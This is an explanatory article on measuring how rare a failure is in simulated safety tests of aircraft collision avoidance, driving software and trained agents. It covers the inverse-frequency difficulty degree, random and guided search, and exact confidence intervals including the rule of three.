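# Measuring the difficulty of a rare failure by the inverse of its frequency, and why search methods miss rare events in simulation

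## What is a simulated safety test, and when is a failure rare?

A simulated safety test places a control system, such as the software that drives a car or keeps an aircraft clear of traffic, in a computer model of its surroundings and checks whether anything dangerous happens. Engineers repeat such tests thousands or millions of times under varied conditions. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) gives the usual reasons for testing in simulation: trying every driving situation on real roads would be expensive, hardly practical and dangerous. A well-built system may fail only once in ten thousand runs, or once in ten million, so a test can easily miss the failure. One simple measure of a failure's difficulty is the inverse of its observed frequency, so a collision in 4 of 20,000 runs has a difficulty of 5,000.

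### The parts of a test

A simulated safety test might involve two aircraft on converging courses, one of which carries an automatic collision-avoidance system. A program called the generator draws the numbers that define the encounter: the speed of each aircraft, the direction from which the second aircraft approaches, their difference in height, and the size of the sensor errors. The probabilities of drawing different values make up the test's sampling distribution.

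The simulator then runs the encounter in small time steps. At each step it passes simulated sensor readings to the avoidance system, receives a steering command and moves both aircraft. Driving simulators work the same way. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe a loop that repeats, for instance, every 0.05 seconds until the car reaches its destination or a time limit expires.

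A monitor (software testers also say "oracle") applies a fixed rule to decide whether what happened counts as a failure. For example, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Finally, the program logs the drawn numbers, the monitor's result and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the simulator's own pseudo-random choices. A run is one execution with one setting of the parameters and one seed.

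A "setting" can be a whole sequence of values, because sensor errors and gusts of wind may change at every step and the generator has to draw them each time. In a teaching version of the two-aircraft encounter at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, only a series of unlucky observation errors misleads the controller into a collision. Even with only ten possible errors at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 sequences, too many for any computer to try.

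Corso and colleagues note that engineers build the sampling distribution from expert judgement or from recorded data, and the choice affects how often a failure appears. Suppose one generator makes a quarter of encounters approach from the left, while another follows traffic records in which only one in fifty does. If the avoidance system fails only on left approaches, and everything else is equal, the same defect will appear 12.5 times as often in the first test as in the second. A rate such as "once in ten thousand runs" therefore depends on both the system and the distribution. The failure probability, p, is the true chance that a run drawn from the distribution shows the failure.

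### Failing runs and failure types

Suppose 10,000 runs of the aircraft test produce 40 near-collisions. In 38 of them the other aircraft came nearly head-on, and in 2 it crossed from the left. A failure type is a class of failures that testers treat as the same problem, so these 40 failing runs may include only two failure types. In a driving example from Osikowicz and colleagues, a car that follows slightly different paths in two runs but jumps the red light in both has failed in the same way twice.

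How finely failures are divided into classes affects how rare each class looks. The near-collisions as a whole have a frequency of 0.4%, but the left-side crossings among them have a frequency of 0.02%. Dividing further by speed, weather and other conditions eventually puts every failing run in its own class. It is probably most sensible to group failures that a single repair would remove, though engineers often learn which failures those are only after they have found the bug. Software can do some of the sorting. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, rerun a failing test, cluster the resulting failures and use statistics to check whether a shortened version of the test still reproduces the original class.

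### When the same setting gives different outcomes

In a deterministic simulator, the same setting always produces the same run. In many simulators, though, runs with the same setting can differ. Some of this variation is deliberate. For example, simulated drivers choose their actions at random, in proportions that match real traffic, and a laser sensor drops a few of its measurements. Fixing the random seed makes this variation repeatable. Other variation is unintended. It occurs when parallel tasks inside a game engine finish in a different order, rounding errors build up, or code depends on the computer's clock, and fixing the seed doesn't make it repeatable.

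Osikowicz and colleagues measured how often repeated runs of the same scenario give different results. They ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and counted the violations of each safety rule. The counts differed between repetitions in 96 scenarios. In 217 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations that the simulator produced. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, the violation counts differed in 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different driving software and different scenarios, so their results can't be used to rank the simulators.

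The randomness can also come from the system under test. One of the three systems Valle and colleagues studied is an industrial elevator dispatcher. Its simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher uses a randomized optimizer, so the same day's passengers can get different elevators from one run to the next.

In one scenario from *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), repeating the simulation changed the verdict. A self-driving car goes around a stationary vehicle near a traffic light where another car is waiting. In 16 of 20 simulations, it stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the waiting car. Across 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, Huai and colleagues found 187 in which collisions appeared or vanished on repetition. They counted only collisions, whereas Osikowicz and colleagues,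 whose CARLA figure is higher, counted any change in any kind of violation.

A little notation helps here. Write θ for a setting and q(θ) for the chance that a run with that setting fails. The failure probability is then the average of q over the sampling distribution:

p = E[q(θ)]

In a deterministic simulator, q(θ) is always 0 or 1, and p is the probability of drawing a setting that fails. In the two-car case, q(θ) is about 0.2. A failure can be rare because the settings that cause it are rarely drawn, or because commonly drawn settings rarely fail. A setting that comes up once in 10,000 draws and always fails contributes 0.0001 to p, as does a group of settings that comes up once in ten draws and fails one time in a thousand. Choosing settings more cleverly would help a great deal with the unusual setting but much less with the common group, where most of the work is running ordinary settings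 repeatedly.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

People use "testing for failures" to mean at least two different tasks. One is to find any run that breaks the rule. Researchers call this falsification, and it ends as soon as they find one such run. The other is to estimate p. In Corso and colleagues' formal definitions, falsification means finding some x that produces a run that breaks the rule, and estimation means computing the expected value, under the sampling distribution, of a variable that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it doesn't.

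An engineer who wants to repair the avoidance system needs examples of failures, while a regulator deciding whether to certify it needs the probability of failure. A search program that concentrates on tight encounters might find near-collisions in 300 of 1,000 runs, or 30%, when the failure probability could be one in a million, because the sampling distribution almost never produces those encounters. The engineer can't tell from the probability alone which encounters to look at.

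Corso and colleagues, and the Stanford AI Lab in its plainer account of the field, list a further aim, which is to find the most likely failure. This is the failing sequence of disturbances with the highest probability under the model. It is more informative than an arbitrary example because the search favours failures that might really occur. Finding it doesn't give an estimate of p, though, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing sequences. There may be very many of them, each with a minute probability.

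### Random search and guided search

Random search is the simplest way to run a test. The generator draws each setting independently from the sampling distribution, without using the results of earlier runs. Any failing run provides an example of a failure, and the share of runs that fail is an estimate of p. But random search needs many runs to find a rare failure. If p is one in 100,000, 10,000 runs have about a 90% chance of showing no failures.

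Guided search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing, because pass-or-fail results don't distinguish one pass from another. For the aircraft rule, one standard score takes the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet, keeps the larger of the two at each moment, and then takes the smallest value over the whole run. An encounter whose tightest moment came at 700 feet horizontally and 60 vertically scores 200. At 520 and 60 it scores 20, and at 450 and 60 it scores −40. A negative score means that the aircraft broke the rule. The search can then look for settings that lower the score. A genetic algorithm does this by keeping the lowest-scoring settings and recombining and mutating them. Other methods plan a path towards failure or train an adversary by trial and error. Corso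 and colleagues warn that such scores usually have many local minima, where every small change raises the score even though there is no failure there. Because the search picks its own settings, the share of failing runs in its log no longer estimates p.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and found that guided, or search-based, testing of driving-software modules was more common in research institutes than in companies. About 53% of the industry respondents concentrated on real-world testing, while 62% of the academics used simulators. The research is also mostly about finding failures. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at one carmaker for their most pressing open questions about testing, then screened 1,389 search results for papers on the top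 two. They kept 17 papers, of which 16 propose ways to generate critical scenarios and one deals with whether testing is complete. One of the 16 also estimates a failure probability. The practitioners liked many of the methods but kept asking whether the generated scenarios were realistic. Their concern is reasonable, because a collision that requires a pedestrian to move in a physically implausible way still counts as a failure found, yet adds almost nothing to p.

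Companies use simulation to run many tests and to cover situations too dangerous to stage. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts at nine companies in six countries. Most described testing that moves from software models to hardware rigs to whole vehicles. One tester described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. No interviewee had a general remedy for this, or a universal threshold for when testing is enough. Nine people, seven of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent an industry, but their complaints match the measurements from CARLA fairly well.

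### The curse of rarity

Failures get harder to find as the system improves, because developers repair the ones they find in testing, and frequent failures show up first. Suppose an early version of the avoidance system fails in one run in 100. Ten thousand random runs will produce about 100 failing logs for the developers to study. If, after some years of repairs, the system fails in one run in 100,000, the same number of runs will most likely produce none.

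Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that dangerous events are so rare, and involve such a huge number of variables, that most of the available data contain hardly any information about them. They attribute the difficulty to this combination. In their view, the shape of the distribution, which engineers often describe as a "long tail" of odd situations, doesn't matter much. Improving the system also adds to the difficulty by making dangerous events even rarer.

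Liu and Feng define the rarity of a class of events as r = −log₁₀ P, where P is the events' probability, so one-in-a-million events have a rarity of 6. They then consider training a neural network on such data, as testers do when they train simulated traffic to provoke a self-driving car. Each training step adjusts the network in a direction estimated by averaging over many samples. If the uneventful samples add only noise to that average, including them makes its variance at least 10^r times as large as it would be with their contributions set to zero. For one-in-a-million events, that is at least a factor of a million. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, which Liu and Feng expect to hold best early in training. Getting the less noisy average also requires a way to recognize the dangerous samples.

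The cited figures for driving are on that scale. In safety-critical perception tasks, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for rebalancing data handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. Measuring a self-driving car's safety in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles.

Whether a failure is rare depends on the product of p and the number of runs, N, which is the number of failures to expect from random search, so no fixed threshold separates rare failures from common ones. When Np is 100, the failure appears routinely. When Np is near 1 or below, whether it appears at all is largely luck. The same defect can be rare for a team that can run 1,000 slow, detailed simulations and common for a team that runs ten million crude ones.

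## How does the inverse of observed frequency measure difficulty?

Unlike Np, the difficulty degree doesn't grow with the number of runs a team can afford. If a failure appears in k of N independent runs, its observed frequency is k/N and its difficulty degree is

D = N/k

D estimates 1/p, the average number of random runs it takes to see the failure once. A failure that appears in 4 of 20,000 runs has a D of 5,000, and it would have the same D if it appeared in 40 of 200,000 runs.

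### The average wait for a failure

To see where that average comes from, imagine a tester who keeps running the simulator and stops at the first failure. Each run fails with probability p, whatever happened in the others, so the first n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester carries out run n + 1 only if those n runs all passed. Adding up the chances of carrying out the first run, the second, the third and so on gives the expected number of runs:

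1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Statisticians call this pattern of waits a geometric distribution, and the waits vary a great deal. If p is one in 5,000, the chance that 5,000 runs all pass is (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 37%. So 5,000 runs have about a 63% chance of showing the failure, and the same holds for 1/p runs whenever p is small. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p runs, here 15,000, because e^−3 is about 0.05. Half of all waits end within 3,500 runs, but one in ten lasts more than 11,500. Passing runs don't shorten the expected wait, so a tester who has seen 5,000 passes still has 5,000 more runs to go on average.

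A structural-engineering example in *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) fits these odds. The failure probability p is about 1.5 in 100,000, so 1/p is about 67,000. The experiment repeated ordinary random sampling 30 times at each of several sample sizes. With 4,000 samples, 29 of the 30 repetitions had no failures. With 256,000 samples, nearly four times 1/p, every repetition had at least one, and the average was 3.7. Together, the 30 repetitions at this larger size had 110 failures in 7.68 million samples, so D, the inverse of the observed frequency, is about 70,000.

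Software testers call the average wait the F-measure. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines it as the expected number of test cases needed to detect a failure. The survey also defines the E-measure, the expected number of failures from a set of tests, and the P-measure, the chance that the set finds at least one. For a failure with p of one in 5,000, the F-measure is 5,000, and a set of 1,000 random runs has an E-measure of 0.2 and a P-measure of about 18%. The survey recommends the F-measure for testing that stops at the first failure. D estimates the F-measure of random search from a test that completes all N runs.

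Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used the same quantity for trained AI agents. They judged each search method by the expected number of runs it needed to find a failure, which for random search is 1/p. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand without falling over. Of the five trained agents they evaluated, the median agent fell once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing that agent fall at least once, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs, more than the developers had used to train it.

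D counts runs, which can take different amounts of time. In the driving task from the same experiments, the median agent crashed once in 1,000 runs, and random search took 2.7 hours on average to find a crash. Finding a fall by the humanoid took 77 hours. The fall is 110 times as rare as the crash but takes only about 28 times as long to find, because each humanoid run is shorter.

### Four failures in one test

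Suppose 10,000 random runs of the two-aircraft test produce 221 near-collisions, which the testers sort into failure types. They also look for a type in which the other aircraft descends from above. This type appeared in an earlier version of the software, and the developers believe they have fixed it.

| Failure type | Failing runs (k) | D | log₁₀ D | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
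| Head-on approach | 200 | 50 | 1.7 | about 150 |
| Left-side crossing | 20 | 500 | 2.7 | about 1,500 |
| Overtaking from behind | 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 | about 30,000 |
| Descent from above | 0 | no value | no value | unknown |

If each run takes a few seconds, a tester can produce a new head-on near-collision in a few minutes. The testers have one example of the overtaking failure, and they should expect to need 10,000 more runs to get another.

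The descent has no difficulty degree, because N/0 has no value. Calling it infinite would mean that the failure can't happen, and the test doesn't show that. The repair may have worked, or the true 1/p may be 15,000 and the testers were a little unlucky not to see the failure, or it may be 15 million and they never had a realistic chance of seeing it. The D of the overtaking failure isn't much more certain, since one more such event would have cut it to 5,000. Confidence intervals can put limits on both difficulties.

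### Why a logarithmic scale suits the number

*Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) gives one in a thousand to one in ten billion as the typical range of failure probabilities in rare-event work, which corresponds to difficulty degrees from 1,000 to ten billion. On a linear scale from zero to ten billion, 1,000 and 1,000,000 would both fall within the first 0.01%, but their base-10 logarithms are 3 and 6. Log₁₀ D also estimates Liu and Feng's rarity, r, using the observed frequency in place of the true probability.

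Each increase of 1 on this scale means that random testing needs ten times as many runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of samples needed to measure p as well as find the failure. If p is about 10^−r, measuring it with an error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples. By that rule, the testers would need around 50,000 runs to measure the frequency of the left-side crossings and a million to measure that of the overtaking failure.

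Equal distances on the log scale also represent equal ratios of failure probability. A repair that moves D from 50 to 100 halves the failure probability, and so does one that moves it from 5,000 to 10,000. Log₁₀ D rises by about 0.3 in both cases, while D rises by 50 in the first and 5,000 in the second.

Using logarithms also keeps one rare failure from dominating an average. The mean of 50, 500 and 10,000 is about 3,500, almost all of it from the single overtaking event. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 630. Even that is a poor summary of three failures this different, and it is usually better to list them. In *Random Testing*, a set of lecture slides, Malaiya (2023) warns against assuming that an "average" fault can represent most faults, since random tests find some faults easily and others hardly ever. Malaiya instead uses a "detectability profile", which keeps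 the easy and hard faults separate.

The scale has the drawback of making large differences look small. A difficulty of 4.3 means twice as many runs as a difficulty of 4.0, which might take an extra month on a slow simulator.

### What changes the number when the system stays the same

As with the left approaches earlier, changing only the generator can change D. D can differ widely between realistic sampling and uniform sampling, which draws equally from every part of a range. Suppose the avoidance system fails whenever the two aircraft close at between 480 and 500 knots. If the generator draws closing speeds uniformly between 100 and 500 knots, D is about 20. If it follows traffic records in which only one encounter in 2,000 has such a speed, D is about 2,000. The uniform figure measures how quickly that test will expose the defect, and the realistic figure measures how often the defect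 would cause a failure in service.

The width of the parameter ranges affects D in the same way. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gives the F-measure of random selection, when tests may repeat, as the size of the input domain divided by the number of inputs that cause failure, so adding inputs that the system handles correctly raises the F-measure. Suppose the system fails only when the other aircraft approaches at an angle between 88 and 90 degrees. If the generator draws angles uniformly from the full circle, D is about 180. If it draws them from 60 to 120 degrees, D is about 30. If the upper limit is set at 80 degrees, the failure never appears.

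These effects compound quickly when there are many parameters. If a test draws ten parameters independently and uniformly, doubling every range without adding any new failing settings raises D by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The same defect that caused a failure once in 100 runs now causes one about once in 100,000.

Grouping follows a simple rule. If each failing run belongs to one type only, the inverses of the difficulty degrees add up:

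1/D(merged) = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂ + …

Merging the three near-collision types that appeared in the table gives 1/50 + 1/500 + 1/10,000 = 0.0221, so the merged D is about 45. This is only slightly below the head-on type's D of 50, and a reader who saw only the merged figure could not tell that the overtaking failure had occurred. Splitting the 200 head-on cases equally among four speed bands would give each band a D of 200.

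D also depends on the length of a run. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If a car crashes about once in 100 million miles, 1/p is about 100 million when each run covers one mile and about 10 million when each run covers ten.

Comparing a difficulty of 5,000 for one system's failures with 500 for another's is therefore almost meaningless unless both tests used the same distribution, grouping and run length. Comparing two versions of one system on the same generator is much safer. If the D of left-side crossings rises from 500 to 5,000 after a repair, and both tests produced enough failures to trust the figures, the repair has made that failure about ten times rarer under that distribution.

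### When two rare things must coincide

Many failures need both an unusual setting and an unusual course of events within the run. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) defines a rare failure using two probabilities: δ, the probability of drawing an input from the region where failures concentrate, and ε, the probability that a run from that region then fails. Failures elsewhere are negligible, so the overall probability of failure is about δε, and the expected number of random runs needed to find one failure is about 1/(δε).

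In the aircraft test, suppose the other aircraft crosses from the left at high speed in one run in 100, and one in 50 of those crossings has a sequence of sensor errors that misleads the controller. Neither event is very rare, but together they produce a failure with a probability of 1/100 × 1/50, or one in 5,000. On the logarithmic scale the difficulties add, so 2.0 for the crossing and 1.7 for the errors make 3.7. A tester who already suspects the crossings can force one in every run, which reduces the difficulty from 5,000 to 50.

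Khandait and colleagues illustrate the effect with a tractor pulling a trailer towards a target position. The rule under test forbids the vehicle from ever arriving, so a "failure" is a successful manoeuvre. Only a narrow set of steering and speed sequences brings the vehicle near the target, and only some of those leave both tractor and trailer at acceptable angles. Tightening the tolerances shrinks ε, and narrowing the set of workable sequences shrinks δ. Experimenters can use either to make the search harder by a known factor.

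The multiplication is right only if ε is the chance within the rare region. Using each event's frequency across all runs instead assumes that the events are independent. Suppose fast left-side crossings occur in one run in 100. Misleading sensor errors occur in one run in 50 overall, but in one in 5 of these crossings, because the crossings take place near a ridge that disturbs the sensors. The true difficulty is 100 × 5 = 500, while assuming independence gives 100 × 50 = 5,000.

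Chip designers have a related measure, a score based on how many events must coincide to trigger a bug. Semiconductor Engineering's *Measuring the complexity of processor bugs to improve testbench quality* describes a "hidden" bug that needs a memory error, an interrupt and a division by zero at the same moment, on top of the conditions for a simpler bug. The article rates a simulated test environment as strong if it finds bugs with a score of 8 or 9, and puts the limit of the most advanced environments at 10. If every event occurred independently in a tenth of the runs, the number of events would equal log₁₀ 1/p, and a bug that needed nine of them would have a D of about a billion. Real events vary in frequency, so a count of them can rank the more frequent of two bugs as the harder one. Three independent events that each happen in half of the runs coincide in one run in eight, whereas a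 single event may happen once in a million runs. However, an engineer can work out the count from the design, before any test has found the bug.

### Other measures of difficulty

An older definition, from *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000), is that the difficulty of a fault for a given technique is the probability that one application of the technique misses it. A fault here is a defect in the program, which can be pictured as the set of inputs that stop failing after a particular repair. The technique could be a code review, a static analysis or a batch of random tests.

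For n random runs, this difficulty is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). If the observed frequencies in the table are right, the difficulty for a batch of 1,000 runs is practically 0 for the head-on failure, about 0.14 for the left-side crossing, and about 0.90 for the overtaking failure. A batch of 10,000 runs would lower the overtaking figure to 0.37. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) likewise makes the difficulty depend on the effort spent, measured for example in staff-days. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) considers several shapes for this dependence, including an exponential curve, where each extra day of work achieves less than the day before, and a constant value of 1, for a technique that can never find the defect.

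In random search, if p is above zero, the chance of missing the failure falls exponentially with the number of runs, reaching about 37% after 1/p runs. If the failing settings lie outside the generator's ranges, the chance stays at 100% regardless of the number of runs. D therefore summarizes Littlewood's difficulty function for random search alone.

The full function carries more information because it also covers other techniques. Suppose a program is equally likely to contain either of two faults, and a batch of random tests misses one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. One batch misses a randomly chosen fault half the time. Two independent batches both miss it (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 41%, of the time, rather than 25%, because a fault that the first batch missed is probably the hard one. If the second batch is replaced with a code review whose strengths are the reverse,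 missing the faults with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the two techniques together miss each fault with probability only 0.09. Littlewood and colleagues prove the general result behind both calculations. It is a good argument against judging a fault by its D alone, because a failure with a D of a million may come from a line of code that a reviewer would question at once.

Wagner notes that the function is hard to determine, because someone would have to analyse every potential fault under every technique. The paper instead uses the overall share of defects that a technique misses, which is admittedly coarse. D is easier to determine because it requires only a log of runs.

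Neither measure includes the harm a failure does. *Method of Evaluating Multiple Scenarios in a Single Simulation Run* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) rates the difficulty of driving scenarios by the frequency and severity of recorded traffic accidents, in order to choose scenarios for simulation. The severity score counts 12 points for each fatal accident and 3 for each injury accident. A clustering program then groups scenarios with similar frequency and severity. These ratings describe how dangerous a kind of situation has been in traffic. They stay the same whichever automated car is under test, even though a car might handle a high-rated scenario without error and fail in a low-rated one.

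Severity weights are useful alongside D, though. Suppose one failure injures someone and has a D of 500, while another kills someone and has a D of 1,500. If an injury counts for 3 points and a death for 12, dividing the weights by D gives 0.006 points of harm per run for the injury and 0.008 for the death, so the rarer failure deserves attention first. The ranking depends on the weights and would reverse if a death counted for 6 points.

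*Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty by the strength of an opponent. The researchers used the CARLA simulator to train the driver of a nearby car, by trial and error, to hinder the car under test. They saved copies of this driver as it progressed from mild to aggressive, and used the copies' behaviour to build a model that takes a difficulty factor between 0 and 1. At 0.2, the opponent changes speed smoothly and barely affects the car behind it. At 0.5, it cuts in more sharply, with hard acceleration and braking. At 0.8, it blocks the other car until they collide.

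Testers can set such a factor in advance, whereas D can only be calculated from the results. The factor would suit training, where a developer wants to raise the difficulty gradually. But it doesn't account for how often real drivers behave like the opponent at 0.8, and it has no natural unit, so 0.8 isn't four times as hard as 0.2 in any definite sense. The opponent was also trained against one particular driving system, and a different system might cope better with the late copies than with the early ones.

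### Is a rare failure a difficult one?

Although D is called the "difficulty degree", it measures rarity, and a rare failure can be easy to find for someone who looks in the right place. Uesato and colleagues' results strongly support this. Random search needed a median of 110,000 runs to find a fall by the humanoid, while their guided search, which learned from the falls of earlier and weaker versions of the agent, needed 33. For the car, the medians were 1,000 runs for random search and 5 for guided search. A third method replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training. Its median was 10,000 runs, but with its worst agent it took 220,000, more than random search needed for any of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle every position on the list.

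Two failures with the same D can also differ in how much any search could help. The unusual setting that always fails and the group of ordinary settings that fails one time in a thousand both have a 1/p of 10,000. Uesato and colleagues show that if a search can choose the setting but not the chance events inside the run, the best strategy is to keep rerunning the setting with the highest failure chance, q(θ). The expected number of runs needed to see a failure is then 1/q(θ), which is one run for the unusual setting and 1,000 for the ordinary group. Khandait and colleagues find the same limit and get past it by also steering the events within the run.

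Common failures can also be hard for a guided search to find. A failure with a D of 50 will almost certainly appear in 500 random runs, but a search whose score leads it to another part of the range may never go near it. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* examines functions on which a genetic algorithm did worse than simple hill-climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes and keeps the improvements. It concludes that several independent factors make a problem hard for a genetic algorithm, and that no theory based on only one of them will succeed. The target's frequency under random sampling is therefore unlikely to account for all of them.

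The objection is right about difficulty in general, but D does measure difficulty for random search. It is most useful as a baseline for other methods, because random search needs no score, training or tuning. Software testers already make this comparison by dividing a method's F-measure by that of random testing, which gives the F-ratio. A ratio of 1 means no gain over random testing, and lower is better. The guided search for the humanoid's fall has a ratio of about 0.0003.

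Like D, the F-ratio counts runs but not the work of choosing them. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) covers methods that spread tests evenly over the range of inputs. A standard version draws ten random candidates and runs the one farthest from its nearest previous test. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of tests, so it can find a failure in fewer runs than random testing and still take longer. Uesato and colleagues' search also required work beyond the runs themselves, as training its network took 70 minutes. The median gain on the humanoid was about 3,100-fold in runs, but 61-fold in hours when training was included.

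## How far can the number be trusted when failures are few?

The difficulty degrees in the table rest on very different amounts of evidence, from 200 near-collisions for the head-on approach to a single one for the overtaking failure. If the testers repeated all 10,000 runs with new seeds, each count would change. For a rare failure the count has an average of Np and a standard deviation of about √(Np), so its relative error is about 1/√(Np), as Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive. Testers don't know Np, so they put the observed count in its place:

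relative error ≈ 1/√k

This gives 7% for the head-on failure, 22% for the left-side crossing and 100% for the overtaking failure. The formula no longer contains N, so twenty failures in 10,000 runs and twenty in ten million give estimates with the same relative accuracy. Beck and Zuev add that neither the number of parameters nor the shape of the failing region affects the accuracy.

### Exact intervals for the four failures

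With one failure, the textbook margin of two standard errors gives impossible values. The lower limit for the overtaking failure's p falls below zero, and inverting that limit gives a difficulty of about −10,000. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) calculates how often this interval contains the true value. With samples of 600 trials and a p of one in 1,000, it does so only 45% of the time, because 55% of the samples contain no failures and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero.

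The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, avoids this. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have had a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would have had a 2.5% chance. For the overtaking failure, the lower limit solves

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.025

which gives a p of about 2.5 in a million. The upper limit solves

(1 − p)^10,000 + 10,000 p (1 − p)^9,999 = 0.025

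which gives about 5.6 in 10,000. The inverses of these limits are about 395,000 and 1,800, so the true 1/p could lie anywhere between them. For larger counts, a spreadsheet can find the limits as the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1, and the 97.5% point of one with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

| Failure type | k | D | Relative error | Exact 95% interval for 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
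| Head-on approach | 200 | 50 | 7% | 44 to 58 |
| Left-side crossing | 20 | 500 | 22% | 320 to 820 |
| Overtaking from behind | 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 1,800 to 395,000 |
| Descent from above | 0 | no value | no value | above 3,300 (one-sided) |

The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is somewhat wider than it needs to be. McGrath and Burke find that, for a margin of 40% around p, the exact interval requires about 40% more samples than its main competitors, which seems acceptable in a safety test.

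The intervals also help in judging repairs. If the left-side crossings fall from 20 to 2 in a second test of 10,000 runs, the new interval is about 1,400 to 41,000 and doesn't overlap the old one, so the repair almost certainly helped. A drop from one overtaking failure to none means very little, because a test of this size has a 37% chance of missing the failure even if p hasn't changed.

### When no failure appears

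The limit for the descent from above comes from the chance that N runs all pass, (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/N

If N runs produce no failures, p is below 3/N with 95% confidence, because any larger p would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts 1/p above N/3, or about 3,300 for the descent. This limit places the whole 5% on one side, since a count of zero can't overestimate p. Software that always leaves 2.5% on each side gives a limit of about 2,700 instead.

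*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving taxis. New York's 13,437 medallion taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, and 617 million to show it with 99% confidence. Koopman and Wagner call these figures optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that the test miles are representative and that crashes occur independently.

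A test with no failures is weak evidence that the failure is absent. If the true 1/p for the descent is 15,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs is 51%. If it is 15 million, the chance is 99.9%, and if the repair removed the failure completely, it is 100%. The result is therefore only about twice as likely after a perfect repair as it is with a difficulty of 15,000. It is much better evidence against a high failure rate. If the descent had a difficulty of 500 before the repair and the repair had no effect, the chance of 10,000 runs without a failure would be about two in a billion, so the developers can be confident that the repair lowered the failure rate.

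Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three at a time when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. In software testing, Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company that helps to certify medical devices with a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing to do or what remaining risk was acceptable, and individual researchers decided from experience when to stop. For purely random inputs, the rule of three would at least set a minimum of three million inputs without a failure to support a claim that the failure probability is below one in a million.

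The limit shouldn't go into a table as though it were an estimate. That would give the descent a difficulty of 3,300 and make a failure that never appeared look three times as frequent as the overtaking failure, which did appear. The same problem arises in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that guidance prescribes the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, and that the resulting frequencies can be higher than the real ones. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues against mixing such limits with ordinary estimates when comparing risks, because combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

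### How a prior gives a finite value

A Bayesian analysis can turn a zero count into an estimate. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the testers believe about p before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which carries about as much information as having already seen a failures in a + b runs. After k failures in N more runs, the average value of p is

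(a + k) / (a + b + N)

A uniform prior treats all values of p as equally likely and has a = b = 1. For the descent, it gives an average p of 1/10,002, or a difficulty of about 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "noninformative" prior, has a = b = 0.5 and gives a difficulty of about 20,000. The two priors would give nearly the same result for the head-on failure, but when the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on a. Averaging 1/p directly under the uniform prior gives infinity, because too much probability remains near p = 0, where 1/p grows without limit. The median of 1/p is finite, at about 14,400.

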